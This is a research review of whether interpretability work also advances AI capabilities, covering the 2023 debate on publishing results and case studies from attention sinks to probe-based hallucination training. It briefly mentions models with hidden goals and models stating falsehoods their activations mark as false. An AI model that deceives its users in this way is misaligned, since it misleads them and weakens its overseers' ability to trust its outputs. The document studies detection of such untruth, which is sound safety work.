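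Nobody in the exchange pointed to a case in which this had happened. Still, the example shows that "safety property" is ambiguous. The term can cover both tendencies, such as a hidden goal, and abilities, such as situational awareness. Explaining how an ability works may help someone strengthen it. Situational awareness would make a model more dangerous, but developers also have commercial reasons to want it, because an assistant that knows what tools and permissions it has is easier to work with.

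Research that targets a system's values can also advance capabilities. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* gave the example of a researcher who might run small experiments in a closed environment to learn whether an AI system keeps its values as it repeatedly improves itself. Any self-improvement technique that worked there would also be available to people who didn't care what happened to the values. The commenter also argued that effective alignment research is capability research almost by definition, because being able to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. Developers have since taken an interest in steering. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire proposed *intentional design*, which would guide models during training.

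Baker accepted that finding the optimization algorithms inside a network, the parts that search for good actions or answers, would help alignment a great deal and capabilities even more. He didn't want researchers to abandon this target, because alignment might be impossible without it. He wanted them to share the results only with the alignment teams at AI laboratories and a trusted group outside them.

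### One technology tree

Others doubted that choosing targets well could keep the overlap small. In April 2023, two researchers published a post on the Alignment Forum about whether people should publish research in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that reverse-engineers a network's computations. The post included statements from several people in AI safety. One of them, identified only as Lucius, thought that interpretability had hardly advanced capabilities because it still worked very poorly.

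He thought alignment would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without training it, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He expected anyone who understood models that well could also make them much more capable, because developers had found the existing designs largely by guesswork and had probably left a lot of room for improvement.

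A commenter on the post, who set a similar test with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, concluded that it is "all one tech tree". In strategy games, a technology tree shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. The commenter argued that the theory of neural networks doesn't have separate branches for building strong AI and directing it, much as quantum mechanics doesn't have separate branches for bombs and reactors. Directing a strong system is probably harder than building one, so whoever works out how to direct it will have learned most of how to build it.

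This objection rests on two assumptions. The first is that every finding helps alignment and capabilities in roughly the same ratio. If the ratio were exactly the same, the choice of target would make no difference. The second is that researchers can't predict which findings will favour alignment. The commenter granted that some insights may favour one goal a little, but doubted that anyone could tell which ones in advance, and thought it might take years after publication to find out. In the sampling model, a team that can't tell which findings favour alignment can't aim for them, so its results look like the broad team's.

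The analogy with physics only partly supports the objection. Bombs and reactors share their basic theory, but a study of how to shield workers from radiation has a fairly predictable use. Interpretability could likewise have shared foundations and separate applications. A project's target would then predict spillover for applied work, such as a detector for one kind of deception, but would predict little for the basic research that both safety and capabilities work need. The 2023 discussion contains too few finished safety applications to check this.

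The objection also gives a reason not to rely on the early record. If both kinds of benefit grow with understanding, researchers who understand little will produce little of either, whatever they aim at. The April post made the same inference. It reported no known attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, but warned that this might only mean interpretability was too far behind current models to be useful to anybody.

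### What to publish

They concluded that no single publication rule fits all interpretability research, and that the decision should depend on how easily a piece of work helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended that researchers first show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish work with low potential widely. For work in between, researchers could post to a forum where many readers care about alignment before submitting to a large conference where most don't.

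They suggested judging a project's potential by how fundamental it is. A basic insight could change how developers design or train networks, so it carries more risk. Detection methods such as probes carry less, and a paper that adds one more known circuit carries very little. This resembles Baker's view but sorts the work differently, because probes can be used for many targets, including the cost savings described earlier, and circuits usually belong to general-mechanism research. By this standard, a routine circuit paper is less risky than a fundamental discovery about values.

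They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, good or bad. Somebody who publishes five minor results without harm has learned almost nothing about what a major one would do. If that expectation is right, the averages in the sampling model are a poor guide, because one finding may outweigh the other ninety-nine.

Superposition was the most likely candidate for a finding of that size. In superposition, a network packs more features into its activations than it has neurons, which is one reason single neurons are hard to read. The two researchers thought that a breakthrough here might make models much easier to understand and also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They thought a method like sparse autoencoders was less likely to advance capabilities than a deeper theory of how transformers store features. Baker expected a solution to do more harm than good,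 unless AI with broadly human-level abilities was close enough for the short-term alignment benefits to matter more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thought that solving it was well worth the effect on capabilities.

Nanda argued in the April post that the choice of what to research comes before the choice to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. He thought it worth asking before publication whether a result would directly help someone improve capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracking more indirect effects, such as an insight that someone else later builds on, was too hard and too paralysing. He counted the influence of induction heads among the direct effects that concerned him,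 but the line is hard to draw because H3's designers were also building on someone else's insight about models.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether mechanistic interpretability deserved special scrutiny, since any basic machine learning research can lead to better models. He expected the effects to vary greatly between types of interpretability. Many existing techniques make a network easier to understand but somewhat reduce its performance, and he thought it especially important to publish those. Like Nanda, he thought researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. A contributor named only as Richard favored publication most strongly. He considered it straightforwardly good to publish almost all of this research, and suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule against helping capabilities rather than weighing the consequences.

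Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its research freely among its members, kept it from everyone else, and promised not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence much better. He gave his reasons separately in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He still supported interpretability, thought secrecy would slow it down, and believed in 2023 that the field was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field ever understood AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first, so it would have to start working in private before that point. He also thought that people who publish direct capabilities research should be the first to stop.

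Soares asks researchers to keep their work closed when it yields understanding that could advance capabilities, whatever the research's target. This avoids having to predict spillover from a project's topic, but someone still has to recognise a dangerous finding.

Secrecy can also harm safety. One commenter replied to Soares that interpretability tools would improve if everybody could use them, just as early cars improved through countless small changes by the people who built and used them. The commenter would rather have capabilities six months further ahead, along with tools that let anyone easily examine a model, than have neither.

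Commenters on the April post disagreed about how much general interpretability research had already helped engineers. One was willing to bet at even money that the ten readings good machine learning engineers most often recommend would include no interpretability article by Chris Olah, a founder of the field who works at Anthropic. This commenter put the odds against inclusion nearer to four to one. The other thought Olah's work did help engineers, but would bet on inclusion only at two to one. Both therefore thought inclusion unlikely, and their dispute about the dangers of publishing rested on quite a small difference in their estimates.

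## Findings about attention, recall and reasoning, 2022 to 2026

Engineers were very quick to use the observation that many attention heads in transformers put a large share of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such a token an attention sink because it receives much attention but carries little relevant content. They wanted a chatbot to handle day-long conversations without running out of memory.

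### Why attention needs a sink

Attention turns scores into weights with a function called softmax:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

A head's attention weights are all positive and add up to one, so it always attends to something. An induction head at a word that hasn't appeared before has nothing to copy, but its weights must still add up to one.

Suppose a text has five tokens and none of them is relevant to a particular head. The head gives the first token a score of 6 and the other four a score of 0. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the first token gets 99% of the weight and the others share the last 1%. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the running total, which is the right result. Xiao and colleagues think the sink ends up at the beginning because every later token can attend to the first one during training.

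They came across this while trying to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the conversation. The obvious way to reduce its size is to keep only the most recent tokens, but when they tried this with Llama-2-13B and a window of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158. The five-token example shows why, since without the first token each of the other four gets 25% of the weight, and a head that used to add almost nothing now adds the average of four irrelevant values.

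Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content. Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, needs no retraining and kept several models stable over texts of 4 million tokens.

StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as a baseline that recomputes all the keys and values in the window for each new token. That baseline is slow, so the speedup looks larger than it would against a faster one, and the method doesn't help in short conversations. It also doesn't extend the model's memory, because whatever leaves the window is lost. Still, Xiao and colleagues list NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library among the software that adopted the method, and such adoption is the third level of evidence.

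The counterfactual gain was probably small. Many people were working on nearby problems, so without this work a delay of months seems more likely than one of years. LM-Infinite, by Han and colleagues (2023), also kept the first tokens together with a window of recent ones. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) had noticed the same behaviour while trying to store models with fewer bits, and they changed attention so that a head could make no update. The programmer Evan Miller proposed another remedy that year.

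### Building the sink into the model

Miller's remedy adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, so the attention weights no longer have to add up to one. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose score and value are both zero. Xiao and colleagues tried it in a model with 160 million parameters, but the model still relied on its first real tokens. They got better results by putting the same learned placeholder token at the start of every training text.

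The open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 use a version closer to Miller's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of each head, and cites both Miller's proposal and attention sinks. With a bias *s*, the weights become

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

If *s* is 6 and the text contains only the four irrelevant tokens from the example, they together get about 1% of the weight and the rest goes to no token. The head can therefore output almost nothing without putting its weight on the first token. This is presumably most useful in the half of gpt-oss's layers that attend to only 128 tokens at a time and so can't reach the beginning of a long text.

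Other developers have had mixed results. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) follows OpenAI's design and credits it with substantially improving models that limit some layers to a short attention window. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the learned sink in all its softmax layers. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports no clear or consistent improvement in perplexity. In several heads, the first token still acted as a sink alongside the learned one, so MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design.

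A team led by Alibaba's Qwen group arrived at another solution from a different direction. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output = output × sigmoid(X·W)

Here *X* is the current token's activations, *W* is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gate near zero silences the head, wherever its attention went. Qiu and colleagues tested more than 30 variants on models with up to 15 billion parameters. Four of their results show how loosely the gain in quality is tied to the sink:

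| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Separate gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate that can't close barely changes the attention sink, yet it achieves 48% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Shared gates achieve 85% of that improvement while leaving most of the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the non-linear step that a gate adds between the two matrix multiplications that produce a head's values and output. Without a gate, those two multiplications collapse into one.

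Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. Before the researchers extended the models' context, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-text benchmark, and the ordinary one scored 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on. After the context was extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on sinks adapts badly when its context is extended, but they offer no theory of why.

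The Qwen3-Next models use the gate, as NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, noted when it gave the paper a best paper award. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues set out to measure what they do in attention. When they analysed the results, they noticed that the sink had disappeared, so the idea for the gate didn't come from attention sinks.

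Detailed explanations mostly came later. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates remove sinks only if they depend on the current activations, and suggests that a sink works as a "learned gate" in models that lack a real one. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting parts and shows that disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves it. This circuit-level explanation, the kind interpretability researchers aim for, appeared more than two years after StreamingLLM. It could still be useful because it implies that a fix for one architecture may not work in another. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence for gating covers only up to 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters, short of the models that companies now deploy.

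### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM saves memory by discarding the middle of a text, so it can't answer a question about page 40 of a contract. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that retrieve this kind of information. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. For example, they hid a claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

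While the model answered, they recorded which token each head attended to most. A head scored a hit when that token lay inside the hidden sentence and was also the token the model was about to write. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied in this way:

retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied / all tokens of the hidden sentence

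A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3–6% of heads qualified in each model they examined.

When the researchers disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%. Disabling other heads at random did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently but invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In many of these failures, the remaining retrieval heads put most of their attention on the first token, the usual attention sink.

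Wu and colleagues were clearly doing interpretability research. They wanted to explain how models find information, took inspiration from induction heads, and presented the result as an advance in mechanistic interpretability. They also suggested that engineers who compress the cache should take care not to disrupt the retrieval heads.

Six months later, two members of the team, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, helped to do that. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that Llama-3-8B needs at least 137 GB of cache for a million tokens, more than fits on a single 80 GB chip. Their method keeps the full cache for the heads that need it, while the others keep only the sink and the most recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM.

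To decide which heads need the full cache, they gave each head or group of heads a number α between 0 and 1 and mixed two kinds of attention:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to the sink and recent tokens

They then trained only the α values, with a penalty that pushed them towards zero, while the model recalled passwords hidden in long texts. Where α stayed high, the head's access to the whole text affected the result. The training took a few hours on eight chips.

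In older models, where each head has its own keys and values, a quarter of the heads needed the full cache. DuoAttention reduced the memory used for long texts by up to 2.55 times and generated text up to 2.18 times as fast. In newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so there is less to save. Half of the heads needed the full cache, and DuoAttention reduced memory by up to 1.67 times and generated text up to 1.50 times as fast. Accuracy fell only slightly in both cases.

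DuoAttention is closer to clear spillover than StreamingLLM, since an explanation came first and a more efficient method followed. But the method relied only partly on that explanation. Xiao and colleagues rejected Wu and colleagues' way of finding retrieval heads because a head's attention pattern doesn't show how much the output depends on that head. FastGen, an earlier method by another group, had already sorted heads by attention pattern to shrink the cache. The retrieval-head study mainly gave Xiao and colleagues confidence that a minority of heads handles long-range context, and a team with only the α procedure could have discovered this itself.

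In January 2026, researchers in Tokyo used retrieval heads to improve a model's answers as well as its running costs. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, switched off a model's retrieval heads and collected the worse answers that resulted. They then trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to the damaged ones. To find out whether the choice of heads mattered, they also created worse answers in other ways. These are the scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, at 128,000 tokens:

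| Source of the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Retrieval heads switched off | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Same number of other heads switched off | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Same number of random heads switched off | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |

For Llama, the method adds 2.28 points, but using answers from a smaller model adds 1.13 without any interpretability. For Qwen3, random heads did slightly better than retrieval heads at this length, though much worse on shorter texts. The finding about retrieval heads therefore contributed about one extra point on one of these models. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to Llama's reliance on a few heads for retrieval, which makes the contrast sharper when those heads are switched off.

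### Finding and editing facts

Ma and Okazaki present their result as an exception. They write that researchers have found components responsible for stored knowledge but have not established effective ways to turn those discoveries into better performance. The best-known work of this kind is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022). It introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, which compares three runs:

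1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the model loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the fact.

Restoring activations near the end of the computation worked, as expected. More surprisingly, it also worked in the middle layers at the last token of "Space Needle". Most of the effect there came from the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

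Meng and colleagues then treated one matrix *W* in such a layer as a lookup table, in which multiplying by a key *k* for the subject returns a value *v* that encodes what the model knows about it. Their method, ROME, chooses a new value *v\** for the subject's key *k\** and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying *W′* by *k\** gives exactly *v\**, so the table returns the new fact. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and steers the change away from them to minimise the effect on other facts. After a single edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model also gives the new answer to rephrased questions. MEMIT, a follow-up by the same group, edited thousands of facts at once.

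Side effects are one reason editing did not become a standard way to improve models. Ma and Okazaki cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which edits harmed models' general abilities. Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that edited models also often fail to infer what follows from a new fact, such as which country a relocated building is now in.

A second reason is that developers have easier options than editing the model. To give a model recent news, they can put the article in the prompt, where a user can check it and a developer can later remove it. And even a perfect edit only replaces one fact with another, without making the model better at anything else.

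Even if model editing had become an important industry, the discovery of where facts are stored might have deserved little of the credit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. ROME worked well even in layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact.

### A second step that starts too late

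*Hopping Too Late*, by Eden Biran and colleagues (2024), examined questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues found that the model identified Lennon in its early layers and only then began to retrieve his spouse. Sometimes this happened too late to succeed, because the remaining layers no longer held the necessary fact.

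They tested this explanation with back-patching. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model from there, which gave the second step more layers. At least one such patch produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong.

The 66% is closer to a ceiling on what a practical method could recover, rather than a gain in accuracy. In a 32-layer model, there are 496 ways to move an activation from a later layer to an earlier one. The researchers could recognise a successful patch because they knew the answer, but a user who doesn't know it can't choose the patch.

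Others have since used the idea. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied models that answer questions about images less accurately than the same questions about text. They moved the activations for the image from later layers back to earlier ones, which closed about a third of the gap on average. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Back Attention*, added a related path to language models that lets lower layers use the results of higher ones. This improved accuracy on five reasoning datasets. Both are successful tests, the second level of evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites Biran and colleagues' work as a possible way to fix faults in models' reasoning.

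Written reasoning is a strong alternative to back-patching. If a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers, Lennon's name becomes part of the text and passes through every layer from the bottom. The second step then has all the layers it needs, without any change to the model's internals. Written reasoning was already common when *Hopping Too Late* appeared, which limits how much developers could gain from back-patching.

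### The addition and indirect-object circuits

Two of the most thorough circuit studies are further from practice. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023), explained how a tiny transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies *f* and combines them using a rule from trigonometry:

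cos(fa)·cos(fb) − sin(fa)·sin(fb) = cos(f(a + b))

The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(f(a + b − c)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. The circuit developed gradually over a long period while the network's accuracy on new examples was still poor, before the apparently sudden improvement called grokking.

A network that only does modular addition is very different from a commercial model, so any spillover from studying it would most likely be indirect. Understanding why networks suddenly generalise, which is known as grokking, might let researchers change training so that it happens sooner. Grokfast, by Lee and colleagues (2024), did speed up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradients, but it relied only on the observation that grokking occurs, not on knowledge of the circuit the network learns.

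The research on sines and cosines came closer to practical use. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found similar patterns in how pretrained language models represent numbers. The next year they proposed FoNE, which gives numbers to a model in this form from the start. On six-digit addition, it reached 99% accuracy with 64 times less data than standard encodings needed. This capability gain came from research on how networks do arithmetic, though its practical value is limited because a model that can use a calculator doesn't need to add well.

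The indirect-object circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to suppress attention to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name.

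The best-known uses of this circuit are in interpretability research. For example, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used it to test whether a program could find circuits automatically. Engineers have no obvious direct use for it, because GPT-2 already solves the task, and knowing how it does so doesn't show where a larger model wastes computation or makes mistakes. The circuit could still help indirectly, since automatic tools developed partly with its help may one day find faults that matter to developers.

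### What counts as interpretability

Attention sinks and the output gate are the two cases with the clearest adoption, but also the two whose status as interpretability is most open to dispute. Potts counts the study of attention sinks and unusually large activations as interpretability, though he grants that much of this analysis is "free-form" and "ad hoc", unlike the structured work that dominates the field.

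*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal, such as a better design. StreamingLLM meets this standard, since Xiao and colleagues explained a failure by what happens inside attention and used the explanation to fix it. According to the same review, researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently and partly for cultural reasons. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, uses narrower categories and separates the mechanistic interpretation of sinks from their use and removal.

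If all seven findings in this group count as interpretability (sinks, gates, retrieval heads, fact editing, back-patching and the two circuits), two have reached widely used software or released models. If only research that presents itself as interpretability counts, none has. The remaining evidence is that retrieval heads and back-patching have been tested successfully, and that other interpretability researchers have used the indirect-object circuit.

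However, the broader definition adds less spillover than it seems to. Xiao and colleagues were trying to make models cheaper to run, so their speed-up was intended, not spillover. Potts can fairly cite it as proof that studying a network's internals is useful, but it isn't evidence that research meant for safety or science also improves capabilities. The gate is even weaker evidence of spillover, because Qiu and colleagues set out to build better models and found the effect on sinks along the way.

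All seven findings concern general mechanisms, so their target can't explain why some reached practice and others didn't. The researchers' aims separate them better. Those who set out to fix a problem in running or training models produced methods that companies adopted, while those who mainly wanted an explanation got at most a promising test. Another possible explanation is whether the finding concerns a heavy demand on resources that developers already face, such as memory for long texts. The two explanations usually fit the same cases, because engineers choose to study such demands. Retrieval heads are the exception that helps to distinguish them. Wu and colleagues wanted an explanation, but the cache already used a lot of memory, and DuoAttention followed within six months.

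## From detecting untruth to training better models, 2023 to 2026

A language model sometimes writes a false statement even though its activations contain enough information to tell that the statement is false. Safety researchers want to detect this so they know when not to trust a model's statements, which makes truth a typical target of safety-property research. Users also want chatbots to give true answers. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers went from detecting truth in a model's activations to using what they detected to make models more accurate and cheaper to run.

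### Steering a model towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They paired each question with several true and false answers, ran the pairs through Meta's LLaMA-7B, and trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many probes did little better than guessing, but the best one was right 83.3% of the time. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's written answers.

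To narrow this gap, they picked the few dozen heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they averaged the activations for true answers and for false answers, and took the direction θ that leads from the false average to the true one. While the model writes, the method shifts each chosen head's output along that direction:

new output = old output + α·σ·θ

Here σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. Because the shift is the same for every token, a developer can build it into the model's weights, which adds almost no computation when the model runs.

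TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative answers, because a model could get a perfect score for truth by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Alpaca and Vicuna, in the table below, are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Main score before (%) | Main score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 42.3 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 |
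| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 |

Shifting LLaMA-7B in a random direction only gave 31.2%, so the direction matters.

Too strong a shift makes the models less helpful. As α grows, the main score rises and then falls because the model declines to comment more often. With the shift, Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the main score by the share of true answers. The shift also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Alpaca's loss rose from 2.56 to 2.92, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 30% less probability.

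On the other hand, LLaMA-7B improved on three tests that were not used to find the directions. The most interesting is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers use to measure general ability. The score rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, though Li and colleagues suspect this was partly because the exam's format resembles TruthfulQA's. A method for making models truthful therefore raised a standard capability score, which is the second level of evidence, a successful test.

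The shift seems to have added little beyond what prompting could achieve. With the same number of labelled questions, putting examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's main score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the shift. Using both gave 51.4%.

Although the project targeted a safety property and improved capabilities, it grew partly out of general-mechanism research. The participant in the 2023 discussion who traced the method to Othello-GPT was probably right, since four of the method's five inventors also wrote the Othello-GPT study, and they cite it as earlier work on editing activations.

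### Probes that grade corrections

The shift does not change how the model is trained. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) went further and used probes to train a model. They work at Goodfire, which presents the method as the first demonstration of its wider plan to guide training with interpretability in a shorter account on its website, also titled *Features as Rewards*.

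In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Checking a long biography takes much more work, because somebody has to look up every date and name. That makes it hard to train models not to state invented claims as fact, which is called hallucination.

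Prasad and colleagues had a language model fact-check a set of answers once, then trained probes to imitate its verdicts. They asked Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's open model with 12 billion parameters, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The questions came from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which had trained probes to spot hallucinated claims in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, then checked about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers. It found support for 65% of them, marked 23% as unsupported, and couldn't settle the rest.

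The labels went into four probes, all of which read Gemma's activations:

1. The localization probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
3. The correction probe estimates the probability that a proposed correction fixes the mistake.
4. The retraction probe does the same for a proposed retraction, in which the model withdraws a claim without replacing it.

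When the classification probe's estimate reaches 0.7, the pipeline prompts Gemma to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemini graded only 15% of the original model's attempted corrections of unsupported claims as successful, compared with 69% of its retractions.

### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose Gemma writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905." The correct year for the prize is 1903. The scores below are invented, but the rules come from the paper.

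The localization probe marks three claims: Warsaw, 1867, and the prize in 1905. The classification probe scores them 0.04, 0.12 and 0.86, so the pipeline generates attempts to deal with the third. Training uses 32 attempts for each flagged claim, but this example uses four, which is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Attempt | Probe score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 1905 to 1903 | 0.91 | 0.91 | +0.515 |
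| Corrects 1905 to 1911 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.245 |
| Withdraws the year 1905 | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.125 |
| Claims to correct the year, but repeats 1905 | not used | 0 | −0.395 |

A good retraction earns less than a good correction because it is easier to write. Its reward is

0.65 × (probe score − λ)

where λ is a penalty that rises when retractions exceed 40% of the attempts. With λ at 0.10, the retraction in the table gets 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. The original Gemma also reads each attempt and checks that it is legible and specific. In the fourth attempt, it notices that the supposed correction maintains the claim, so the reward is zero.

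The average reward is 0.395. Training then makes the first and third attempts more likely and the other two less likely. Nobody checks the date of Marie Curie's prize at this stage. The reward comes from probes that learned from many earlier examples what a successful correction looks like in Gemma's activations.

After training, the pipeline uses the same probes while the model answers a user. It collects several attempts, finds the action that most of them take, and keeps the attempt with the highest probe score among those. Here three of the four attempts are written as corrections, and the highest-scoring one gives 1903. The pipeline inserts that correction into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

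### Where the reduction came from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 new questions. They also report that, averaged over three training runs, an answer from the original model contains about 64 checkable claims.

| System | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained model without probes | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
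| The same, after counting what the corrections repaired and damaged | 7.4 |

The first step accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. It is the only part a user would get from the trained model alone. It is also somewhat surprising, because the rewards were for corrections, not the original answers.

The second step contributes another 35 points, because the model makes fewer mistakes once a correction is in the text. Goodfire acknowledges that much of this doesn't require training, since inserting the untrained model's corrections already produced a reduction of 24.9%. The last 13 points come from repairs to individual claims, minus the damage from false alarms. When the classification probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept the claim more than a third of the time. The trained model almost never did, presumably because training rewarded only corrections and retractions.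 It therefore wrongly corrected or retracted about one true claim per answer.

So most of the improvement depends on running probes while the model writes. To copy it, a developer would have to deploy the probes as well as the trained weights.

Extra computation at answer time also helped. The original Gemma corrected or retracted 17% of flagged hallucinations with one attempt at each, and 31% when the probes chose among 32 attempts. With 256 attempts, the probes' choices beat Gemma's own ratings by nearly 15 percentage points, so the activations contained a better ranking than the model could state. After training, choosing among 32 attempts raised the success rate only from 52% to 55%, so the gains from training and from extra attempts largely overlapped.

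General ability stayed about the same or fell slightly. The trained model scored 67.2% on MMLU, down from 69.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less. At least one of these tests could easily have missed a change because it captured so little of the model's ability. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, in the team's set-up, although Google reports 83.8%.

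The measurement of hallucinations also has a weakness, because Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to be wary of gains that inventors measure themselves. It reproduced five other methods of training models to be factual, and none fully matched its published results. On a common benchmark, none of the five produced a model that was significantly better overall than the one it started from. Several rewards had encouraged a particular length or format instead of truth. One counted any claim with supporting evidence as correct, even if the claim was irrelevant, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant claims.

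Prasad and colleagues checked for some of these failures. Without inserted corrections, their trained model made as many claims per answer as the original, so it hadn't just become vague. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better than the original's 50.9% of the time. These checks make it less likely that length or style explains the result, but an independent reproduction would be much stronger evidence.

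### Stopping once the answer is right

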